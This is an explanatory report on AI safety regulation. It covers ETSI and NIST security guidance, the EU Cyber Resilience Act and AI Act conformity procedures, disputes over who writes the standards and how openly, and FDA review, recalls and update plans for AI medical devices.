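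ETSI, Europe's standards organisation for telecommunications, has published EN 304 223 on the security of AI models and systems. It is based on a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering a product's life from design to disposal. To follow it, the home-care assistant's provider would have to assess threats, keep track of its data and models, secure its suppliers, test before release, supply updates and dispose of patients' data properly at the end. Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it for that purpose.

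In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its March 2025 report on adversarial machine learning gives common names to attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection, and warns that the known defences have serious limitations. In December 2025, NIST issued a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. A January 2026 draft sets out good practice for automated benchmark tests of language models, such as deciding beforehand what a test is meant to measure and reporting the uncertainty in the results. NIST does not set a passing score for products, but its guidance would make results from different providers easier to compare, which regulators need before they can choose a sensible threshold.

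### The Cyber Resilience Act

An intruder could listen through a talking bear's microphone by exploiting a weak password or an unprotected Bluetooth connection, without attacking its AI. The draft cybersecurity standard for AI leaves such ordinary weaknesses to other rules. In Europe, the most important of these rules will be the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI.

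A product covered by the Act must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must keep out unauthorised users, protect the data it stores and sends, collect only the data it needs, and be able to receive security updates. The manufacturer must also list the product's software components, test its security regularly, correct vulnerabilities without delay and publish details of those it has fixed. It must normally provide this support for at least five years.

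The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The security requirements themselves apply from 11 December 2027. Internet-connected toys that talk or film are on the Act's list of "important" products. Their makers will be able to assess the toys' security themselves only if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards or an equivalent scheme.

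The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities looks like the firmest minimum in any of these laws, because it allows none. It is awkward for products built on language models, since prompt injection is well known in the field and has no complete remedy. Read literally, the ban means the home-care assistant could never go on sale if a planted message ever worked. However, the requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", so a provider could argue that its ordering tool makes the weakness unexploitable in practice.

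Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements for both the product and the handling of vulnerabilities. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A firm that sells hiring software can therefore prepare one set of security evidence for both laws, but it must address poisoned training data as well as ordinary security measures such as strong passwords. It must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so the home-care assistant could not use this route if the law classed it as one.

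### Who sits on the committee?

Much of the criticism of the European standards concerns who writes them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, and Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, and civil society organisations had 9% of the membership. Companies that must meet a standard have an obvious reason to keep it undemanding, or to base it on methods that they already use and their smaller rivals do not.

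The European Commission replies that technical standards need people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of standards. This is fair, because a committee with no one who has built a medical chatbot would probably write poor tests for one. The Commission also cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two counts may differ because one treats consultants as business and the other may include some of them among the independent experts. Outsiders can't easily check, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there doesn't show each expert's employer.

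Some of the weaker groups do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. EU grants help pay for this work, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but they must cover standards of every kind. The Commission accepts that the cost and length of the work still make it hard for such organisations to take part.

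### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

Whether 78% accuracy is acceptable for Spanish speakers is partly a question about discrimination, which statisticians have no special authority to answer. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy for such decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants legislators to keep the definition of fundamental rights and ethical values out of standards. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) also calls for laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little to interpret.

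The Commission replies that it remains in control. Its officials observe the committee's meetings, it reviews each standard before citing it, and member states or the European Parliament can object afterwards. In February 2025, about twelve officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and how they fitted together, so the review is more than a formality. But the Commission also says that it may not interfere with technical content if a standard matches the law and the committee followed the rules. Where the law asks only for an "appropriate level", a standard can comply without specifying that level. BEUC's remedy would address this better than a stricter review, but it would require legislators to make decisions they have so far avoided.

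### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, along with the committee's minutes and working documents.

The European Commission had already answered some of these points in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it described transparency as a key principle of standards work and part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the same code forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

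Both sides relied on a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission argued that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited, because a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The organisations' national members sell standards and even drafts, and the German version of the risk-management draft costs from €173.40. On the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited in October, but the minutes that would explain its wording are still confidential.

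The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In her letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects the standards to meaningful review. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. CEN and CENELEC point to their public consultations, a website and a newsletter on the AI work, and in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Work Programme* (2026) they promise more transparency. Consultation lets outsiders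 object to a clause but does not show who proposed it or which stricter version the committee rejected.

### Is it too early for standards?

The standards are also late. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* reports that CEN and CENELEC announced measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. In February 2026 the Commission said it was still concerned about the delay. It could write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or poor standards, but it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. Legislators have since amended the Act, which will now take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

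Part of the delay may be due to the difficulty of standardising AI tests. A committee can standardise a test of whether a teddy bear's eyes come off because laboratories have long agreed on how hard to pull. They have not agreed on how to attack a chatbot, and an attack that works this year may be useless against next year's models. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but the cybersecurity draft states that techniques "cannot be equally mature" for every type of system.

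CEN-CENELEC responds, in effect, by standardising the steps now and letting the techniques change. Providers must identify the attacks that matter, test against them and justify what they did, but they can adopt a better attack without waiting for a new edition of the standard. This is sensible for a general standard covering every kind of high-risk system, but less convincing for narrower products whose failures people already know how to count. For products that read medicine labels, for example, a committee could agree within a reasonable time on a test set of 1,000 photographs of labels in several languages, taken in poor light, and on how many a product must read correctly.

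## How does the European Union's procedure work?

Under the EU's AI Act, only high-risk AI systems have to pass a conformity assessment before sale, and legislators have postponed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. But providers can already work out which procedure they will face, and many will assess their own systems.

### Two ways to become high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI software that is itself a regulated product, such as some medical software, is also high-risk if it needs outside assessment.

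The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a household gas boiler. AI that makes the boiler burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Gas appliances need outside assessment, so this AI would be high-risk. AI that learns when a family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the family cold or raise its bills.

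The same reasoning applies to FoloToy's talking bear. The guidelines give a toy that recommends music as an example of a harmless AI toy. But under them, wrong outputs are failures and psychological trauma is harm to health, so a bear that tells a child where to find knives probably contains a safety component. A toymaker can avoid assessment by an outside body only by applying harmonised standards, and the European Commission would still treat the AI as high-risk.

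An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers specified uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For example, it includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that assesses only companies. In education, it includes software that decides admissions, marks students' work or detects cheating in exams.

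Whether a product is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, as shown by its instructions, contracts and advertising. A firm can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertisements show the product ranking job applicants. The European Commission would also treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its provider offers it for almost any task and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Many ordinary chatbots could be high-risk on this reading unless their providers write clearer limits.

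The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them anyway. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk and performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. In a recruitment office, an exempt system might put CVs into a standard format or correct the grammar in a finished interview report. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them, is never exempt.

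Adding a human reviewer is not enough because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, human oversight does not change what a system is for, although it may help to show that the system's task is minor. Dividing a ranking tool into several harmless-looking modules is not enough either, because the European Commission would judge them together if their combined output influences decisions about people.

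The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form but kept these duties. An authority may still learn of a wrongly exempted system only after someone complains.

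### Which procedure applies?

Article 43 of the AI Act assigns each high-risk system a conformity assessment procedure. Annex VI describes internal control, in which the provider assesses itself, and Annex VII describes assessment by a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Annex VII procedure closely follows one of the stricter procedures in existing product law.

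| System | Procedure | Outside examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses except biometrics | Annex VI | None |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses | None under Annex VI, a notified body under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, without full use of such standards | Annex VII | Notified body |
| AI in toys, lifts, gas appliances and similar products | The product's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Notified body, unless product law allows an alternative based on standards |
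| AI in machinery | Machinery law | Depends on the machine |

The Commission's common specifications would count as standards in this procedure. A maker of toys or similar products can use the standards-based alternative only if it also applies standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, using their CVs and an online test. Recruitment is a listed use. The tool doesn't qualify for the exemption, because it evaluates people from their personal data. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that such a tool may be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

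The provider first prepares a technical file. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes its nine sections. In them, the provider explains what the tool is for, how it developed the tool, and how people can monitor and control it. The provider must justify its performance measures and describe how it manages risks. It also lists the standards it applied and changes to the tool, and includes a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

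Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, confirms from the file that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking, registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling it. The provider may do all this even if no harmonised standards exist, whereas a toymaker in that position would need a notified body.

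The provider's tests might show that the tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of equally qualified women. The Act requires the provider to look for such bias and address it. But if the provider wrongly decides that the remaining gap is acceptable, nobody outside the company has to see the figures before the tool goes on sale, though an authority can demand the file later.

Legislators chose internal control for an initial period because existing certifiers had experience with product safety but little with risks such as discrimination. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for these uses without new legislation from the Parliament and Council.

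### A face-recognition system

Suppose another company sells casinos a system that compares visitors' faces with photographs of people who have asked to be kept out because they gamble too much. The system performs remote biometric identification, which is on the list. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not on the list, because the phone only checks whether its user is who they claim to be.

The casino system's provider prepares the same kind of technical file, but it can use internal control only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. The only standard the Commission has cited so far covers quality management, so the provider would currently need a notified body.

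The notified body audits the provider's quality management and examines the technical file. It can ask for more evidence and run its own tests, for example to check whether the system mistakes dark-skinned visitors for banned gamblers more often than it does other visitors. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years. The provider then signs the declaration and adds the CE marking, followed by the notified body's number. The body continues to audit the provider and may test the system again.

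More standards could reduce this scrutiny. Once standards cover all the requirements, a provider that follows them is allowed to assess its own face-recognition system. Self-assessment would be reasonable if the standards set a maximum error rate for each group of people, but it is harder to defend if they resemble the current draft on risk management, which lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

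### An AI-controlled machine

The third product is a robot arm that packs boxes. Its cameras detect people nearby, and its AI slows or stops the arm before it can hit them. The AI is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, and it continues to learn from what the cameras record. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so the AI is high-risk.

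The manufacturer's technical file covers ordinary hazards, such as crushed fingers and electric shocks, as well as the AI. A notified body can examine a specimen of the robot, and the manufacturer then checks that the robots it produces match the specimen. Alternatively, the body can examine each robot or approve the manufacturer's whole quality system. After the assessment, the manufacturer signs the declaration and puts one CE marking on the robot.

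Under the rules in place until July 2026, this assessment would have included the AI Act's requirements. The European Union has since moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which covers products regulated mostly by their own laws. The Act still determines whether a machine's AI is high-risk, but its detailed requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until there are standards for AI in machinery.

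This arrangement spares manufacturers from reconciling two laws. How well it protects workers depends on requirements that the Commission still has to write. The amending regulation calls for a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act, so the Commission cannot simply drop the difficult parts.

### Risky products outside the high-risk class

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body but were not writing on its behalf, listed the products covered by the EU laws that the Act relies on and matched each product with the procedures its maker may use. They found two serious gaps.

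Under the rule for safety components, AI in a product that does not need outside assessment is not classed as high-risk, however dangerous a fault in the AI might be. Suppose an AI system decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals and fails to notice a person in the field. In its guidelines, the Commission recognises such a system as a possible safety component. But if machinery law lets the manufacturer assess the sprayer without an outside body, the AI is not high-risk under this rule. Legislators set the assessment procedures in most product laws before they had considered how AI might change the danger.

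Custom-made medical devices are another example. Most of them need no outside assessment, even when a doctor might rely on the device for a decision that could lead to a patient's death. Jacobs and colleagues consider this exception a failure of legislative design. The provider avoids all of the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the notified body.

The second gap is in quality management. Under some product procedures, a notified body examines the product but never audits how the manufacturer monitors and corrects it. Examining a good specimen may be enough for a door hinge, because the manufacturer can make the rest the same way. But an AI system can change through retraining or behave unexpectedly with new users, so Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor has to examine both the system and the organisation that maintains it.

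Their article discusses the Commission's proposal to amend the Act, which would have added the missing audit but removed a guarantee that the notified body would examine the AI itself. The final regulation requires both the audit and the examination. It also requires continued surveillance of the provider's quality management, which closes most of the second gap for products such as toys and lifts.

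That rule does not cover machinery because machinery was moved to Section B. The Commission must include quality management in the new machinery requirements, but the amending regulation does not add an audit to the procedure in which a notified body examines only a specimen. The rule is also unclear for a toymaker that applies harmonised standards and assesses its own toy, because the assessment must cover quality management but no notified body is involved to audit it.

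### Is one assessment enough?

The EU relied on existing product procedures to avoid assessing the same product twice. Otherwise, a lift manufacturer might need one body to assess the lift and another to assess the AI that closes its doors, and the two could make conflicting demands. A body that already assesses lifts is also likely to understand the harm that doors can cause by closing too soon.

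These are good reasons to have a single assessment, but they do not justify leaving a dangerous AI component out of the high-risk class when no outside body assesses the product, because there is then no outside assessment to duplicate. The Machinery Regulation's rule on self-evolving safety components is a better approach. Other product laws could require outside assessment when an AI failure might cause serious injury, and the manufacturer would still follow only one procedure.

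Such a change would send more products to notified bodies, which are already scarce. Legislators could limit it to products with severe hazards, such as AI-controlled saws, so that makers of less dangerous products, such as AI-controlled toasters, would not have to wait for an assessment.

To reduce duplication further, the European Commission must identify, by 2 August 2027, the AI Act duties that other product laws already cover to at least the same standard. It may then limit those duties for particular products, but it may not lower the overall level of protection.

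### What the July amendments changed

The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They took effect on 27 July. The requirements for listed uses, such as hiring and face recognition, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

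The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, including the gas boiler's AI. The change mainly spares makers of products such as robot vacuum cleaners from having to argue that every AI feature is harmless.

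Some products need outside assessment only because they might interfere with radio signals. Their AI no longer counts as high-risk for that reason, unless the interference could affect health and safety. The correction is sensible because a radio test reveals little about whether the AI is dangerous.

### Was the delay justified?

Legislators said the delay was needed mainly because standards and guidance were late and many member states had not set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act required. Without standards, a hiring company might pay for tests in 2026 and have to repeat them when an agreed method appeared. Every provider of high-risk biometric systems would have needed a notified body when few such bodies were ready.

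The drawback of the delay is that providers can sell hiring and credit software for 16 more months without meeting the Act's requirements. A better standard in 2028 will not help someone who loses a job because of a biased ranking in 2027. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but they do not require the same technical file or assessment before sale.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may stay outside the requirements for years. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

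If the hiring company sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after December without a conformity assessment, provided the design does not change significantly. The later date gives companies 16 more months to put products on the market under the old rules. It may also discourage them from making major improvements to those products, because the improved versions would fall under the new rules.

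Missing standards are a better reason to delay the accuracy and robustness requirements than to delay the others, because a provider can describe what its tool is for, list the risks, keep records and register the tool without an agreed European test. Legislators could have introduced these duties first, but they set fixed dates for all the requirements. If important standards are still missing in late 2027, providers will have the same argument for another delay.

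### When does an update make a new system?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The Act's explanatory text lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that could affect compliance.

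The provider can declare some changes in advance. The hiring company might state in its technical file that it will retrain its tool every month on recent applications. It could promise to release a new version only if accuracy stays above 90% and the tool recommends equally qualified men and women at rates less than 3 percentage points apart. If the original assessment covers this plan, the monthly updates don't need a new assessment. An update with a 5-point difference would fall outside the plan, as would a new feature that judges applicants' facial expressions.

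The plan has to be specific to be useful. If the company wrote only that it would "improve the model when necessary", it could describe almost any later change as planned. Under internal control, the company also judges its own plan, so an authority may not see a vague one until something goes wrong.

Customers can also take on a provider's duties. The European Commission says this happens when an employer turns a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool. Under the July amendments, the chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

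Responsibility is harder to establish when several organisations change the same system. Ferrario gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients have priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also changes how the system treats different ages and explains its decisions. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make other changes without the provider's oversight.

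Suppose a hospital has changed an AI system whose accuracy remains stable but whose explanations have become useless. The provider insists that it is still the same system, and doctors disagree. Under the AI Act, stable accuracy isn't enough to settle the dispute, because the system must also meet other requirements, such as those on transparency and human oversight. If the hospital's changes amount to a substantial modification, the hospital may become the provider and have to arrange a new assessment.

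Ferrario proposes a test based on a philosophical account of when a man-made object remains the same object. An AI system stays the same if it keeps the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meets those requirements to the same degree. The hospital system would fail this test unless the provider had planned the changes in advance.

The proposal shows that a system can change in important ways while its accuracy stays the same. As a legal rule, however, it could be too strict. An update that raised accuracy from 90% to 93% would change how well the system met its requirements, so it might count as creating a new system even though patients were safer. The Act's test is more practical because it depends on whether the change affects compliance or purpose, but providers can apply it consistently only if they recorded measurable requirements at the start.

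Ferrario also finds that the Act has no clear test for whether two separate systems on the market are the same. The lack of a test matters more since the July amendments, which let a provider keep selling the same "type and model" after the new rules start to apply. If the hiring company sells one version to supermarkets in 2027 and a slightly different one to banks in 2028, it will want to call them the same model. Ferrario proposes that providers describe each system's purpose precisely and report its performance in a standard form, so that an authority can compare the two versions.

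## How are AI medical devices reviewed before sale?

The FDA reviews medical devices and has the longest record of checking AI products before sale. In 1995 it authorised PAPNET, a program that looked for abnormal cells in cervical smears. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts ten authorised AI devices in the first ten years and 253 in 2024 alone. Many of these products have been in use for years, so researchers can compare the evidence companies had before sale with what happened afterwards. This is not yet possible for the EU's high-risk systems.

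By 5 September 2026, the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The real total is probably higher, because the agency compiles the list by searching its published summaries for AI terms.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review. Most Class II devices, including most imaging software, need a clearance called a 510(k). Class III devices, whose failure could do the most harm, generally need premarket approval. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can ask for De Novo classification. The software firm IntuitionLabs sorted the entries on the FDA's list by route in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026).

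| Route | What the company has to show | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | No equivalent exists, and general rules or rules for that type of device can control its risks | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Clinical investigations show that the device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

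To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as an older device, called the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the standard is comparative, the FDA can clear a device without reconsidering how accurate such devices should be. The predicate doesn't have to use AI, and the company doesn't always have to test its device on patients.

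De Novo devices can become predicates themselves. In April 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor looking at them. A company whose product has the same intended use can now seek 510(k) clearance by comparing it with IDx-DR. That company doesn't have to justify a new category of device, and patients get a choice of products sooner. However, any weakness in the evidence for the first device can carry over to later ones.

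Premarket approval, which very few AI products go through, is much more demanding. The company submits the protocols and results of its clinical investigations, including any complications. The FDA normally has a panel of outside experts review the first device of a kind at a public meeting.

### One device's submission

In this invented example, a company has developed software that marks possible nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on adults' chest X-rays. A radiologist makes the diagnosis. The company pays the FDA's fee and applies for 510(k) clearance, naming older nodule-marking software as its predicate.

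The company first measures the software's standalone accuracy, which is its accuracy without a radiologist. It collects 1,000 X-rays that it did not use in training, 200 of which show a nodule confirmed by a more detailed CT scan. The X-rays come from three hospitals in different parts of the country, a number the FDA suggested in draft guidance in January 2025. The software flags 180 of the 200 X-rays that show a nodule, so its sensitivity is 90%. It leaves 720 of the other 800 unflagged, so its specificity is also 90%. The predicate had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%.

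In the test, 69% of the marked X-rays showed a nodule. In ordinary use the share would be much lower, because fewer patients have nodules. If 2% of patients have one, then among 1,000 patients the software would mark the X-rays of 18 of the 20 who have nodules, along with 98 who don't. Only about one marked X-ray in six would show a nodule, and radiologists might start to ignore the marks.

A reader study can show whether radiologists find more nodules when they use the software. Twelve radiologists read the same X-rays with and without it, several weeks apart so that they don't remember the images. With the software, they find 82% of the nodules instead of 75%, but raise a false alarm on 10% of the clear X-rays instead of 8%. The software alone found 90% of the nodules, so the radiologists are dismissing some of its correct marks. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, the software would help radiologists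 find one or two more nodules and cause about 20 more false alarms.

The company then breaks down the standalone results by age, sex, race and type of X-ray machine. The software finds 159 of 170 nodules (94%) on X-rays from fixed machines but only 21 of 30 (70%) on X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. With just 30 cases, the true detection rate for portable machines could be from about 51% to 85%. The company can improve the software, collect more portable X-rays or stop claiming that the software works on them.

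Because the software connects to a hospital's network, the company must also submit a cybersecurity file. The file lists the software's components, describes how an intruder might reach patients' scans or alter the marks, and explains how the company will find and repair weaknesses after sale.

Finally, the company writes the labelling, including the instructions and a summary of the test results. It limits the intended use to fixed X-ray machines. The FDA can hold the company to that limit, but it doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so a hospital may still use the software on images from portable machines.

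### When the claim covers every kind of image

Software that marks nodules is fairly easy to test because it has one task. Other AI products sharpen scans, or build them from less data so that patients spend less time in the scanner or receive less radiation. Makers often claim only that these products produce diagnostic images of the body, but doctors use those images to look for hundreds of things.

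Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the FDA reviews such claims. They work at the agency but wrote in a personal capacity. Companies generally support a broad claim with laboratory measurements, overall ratings of image quality and sample images from patients. They generally don't have to show that a doctor can find a particular disease in the images.

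Testers can judge the quality of a scan in three ways. They can calculate a number from the image, such as how far the signal stands out from the noise. They can ask radiologists to rate the image from 1 to 5. Or they can give radiologists a task, such as finding tumours, and count how often they succeed. Calculating a number is the cheapest method, and giving radiologists a task is the most expensive.

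Scans that look better can be worse for finding cancer. Delfino and colleagues cite a study in which three radiologists looked for cancer that had spread to the liver, using ordinary CT scans and AI-processed scans made with less radiation. The radiologists rated the AI scans higher on average (3.6 against 3.4), and the signal stood out better from the noise. Yet they found only 136 of 161 tumours (84.5%) on the AI scans, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the ordinary ones. The lower dose may explain some or all of the difference, because the study did not test it separately from the AI.

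A conventional scan made from too little data looks bad, so a radiologist knows not to trust it. Delfino and colleagues added an artificial lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed the image from an eighth of the usual data. The lesion disappeared from both the conventional image and the AI image, but the AI image still looked good enough for a diagnosis.

There is a strong argument that the FDA can't reasonably require a clinical study for every use of a general imaging product. A company can choose to test its product on a specific task and then advertise it for that task. The FDA could go further and require tests of the two or three tasks where a missed finding would do the most harm, such as finding small tumours. This would have revealed the problem with the liver scans at a fraction of the cost of testing every use.

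### Does the review work?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list with the agency's recall records. It used the FDA's summaries to group the devices by whether they had no reported clinical validation, were tested on existing patient data or were tested in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start.

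Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

The researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of those without it were recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies more evidence.

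The study's figures support some form of clinical testing more than they support prospective trials in particular. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, said that the vast majority of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, according to MedTech Dive. But few AI devices of any kind have been through them, so this alone does not show that trials prevent recalls.

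A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Neither study had enough recalls to measure the effect precisely.

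Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. In the United States, a recall can be a software correction sent to hospitals, with no product returned. A recall also depends on someone noticing the fault, which is more likely with a widely used product. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but had 92% of the recalls, although the study suggests that investors may press those companies to launch too early. Software that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled if its label discloses that error rate.

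Neither study can show whether the FDA's review is better than no review, because every device in both studies had been through it. The studies can only help answer whether the agency should ask for more evidence.

RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 903 AI medical devices, which found that almost a quarter of submissions stated that the company had done no clinical performance study. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for registered trials and published papers. He could link only 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

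Despite Lunde's result, companies may have tested the other 1,354, because they can measure accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial. Accuracy may be enough for software that measures heart volume, but it is less reassuring for the nodule marker. Finding more nodules helps patients only if some are dangerous and doctors can treat them in time, and every false alarm leads to another scan.

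The FDA has said that the devices on its list met its requirements, including a check that the company's studies covered a suitable range of patients (AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked about the recall study, the health department, which oversees the FDA, replied that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers. Neither statement addresses whether devices with less evidence are recalled more often. Trade groups have objected to the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices because they say uniform demands would burden the makers of low-risk products. Their objection is a reason to ask for more evidence only where an error could be serious.

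### Updates agreed in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI products that improve with new data, the company can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025.

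The maker of the nodule marker might plan to retrain its software every year to work with new models of fixed X-ray machine. It would test each version on 1,000 X-rays not used in training or earlier tests. It could release the new version only if sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90% and sensitivity in every patient group was no more than 2 percentage points below that of the version the FDA originally cleared.

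A year later, the company retrains the software for a new machine. Sensitivity is 91%, specificity is 90%, and no group's result has fallen by more than 1 point. The update falls within the plan, so the company records the results, revises the labelling and releases the new version.

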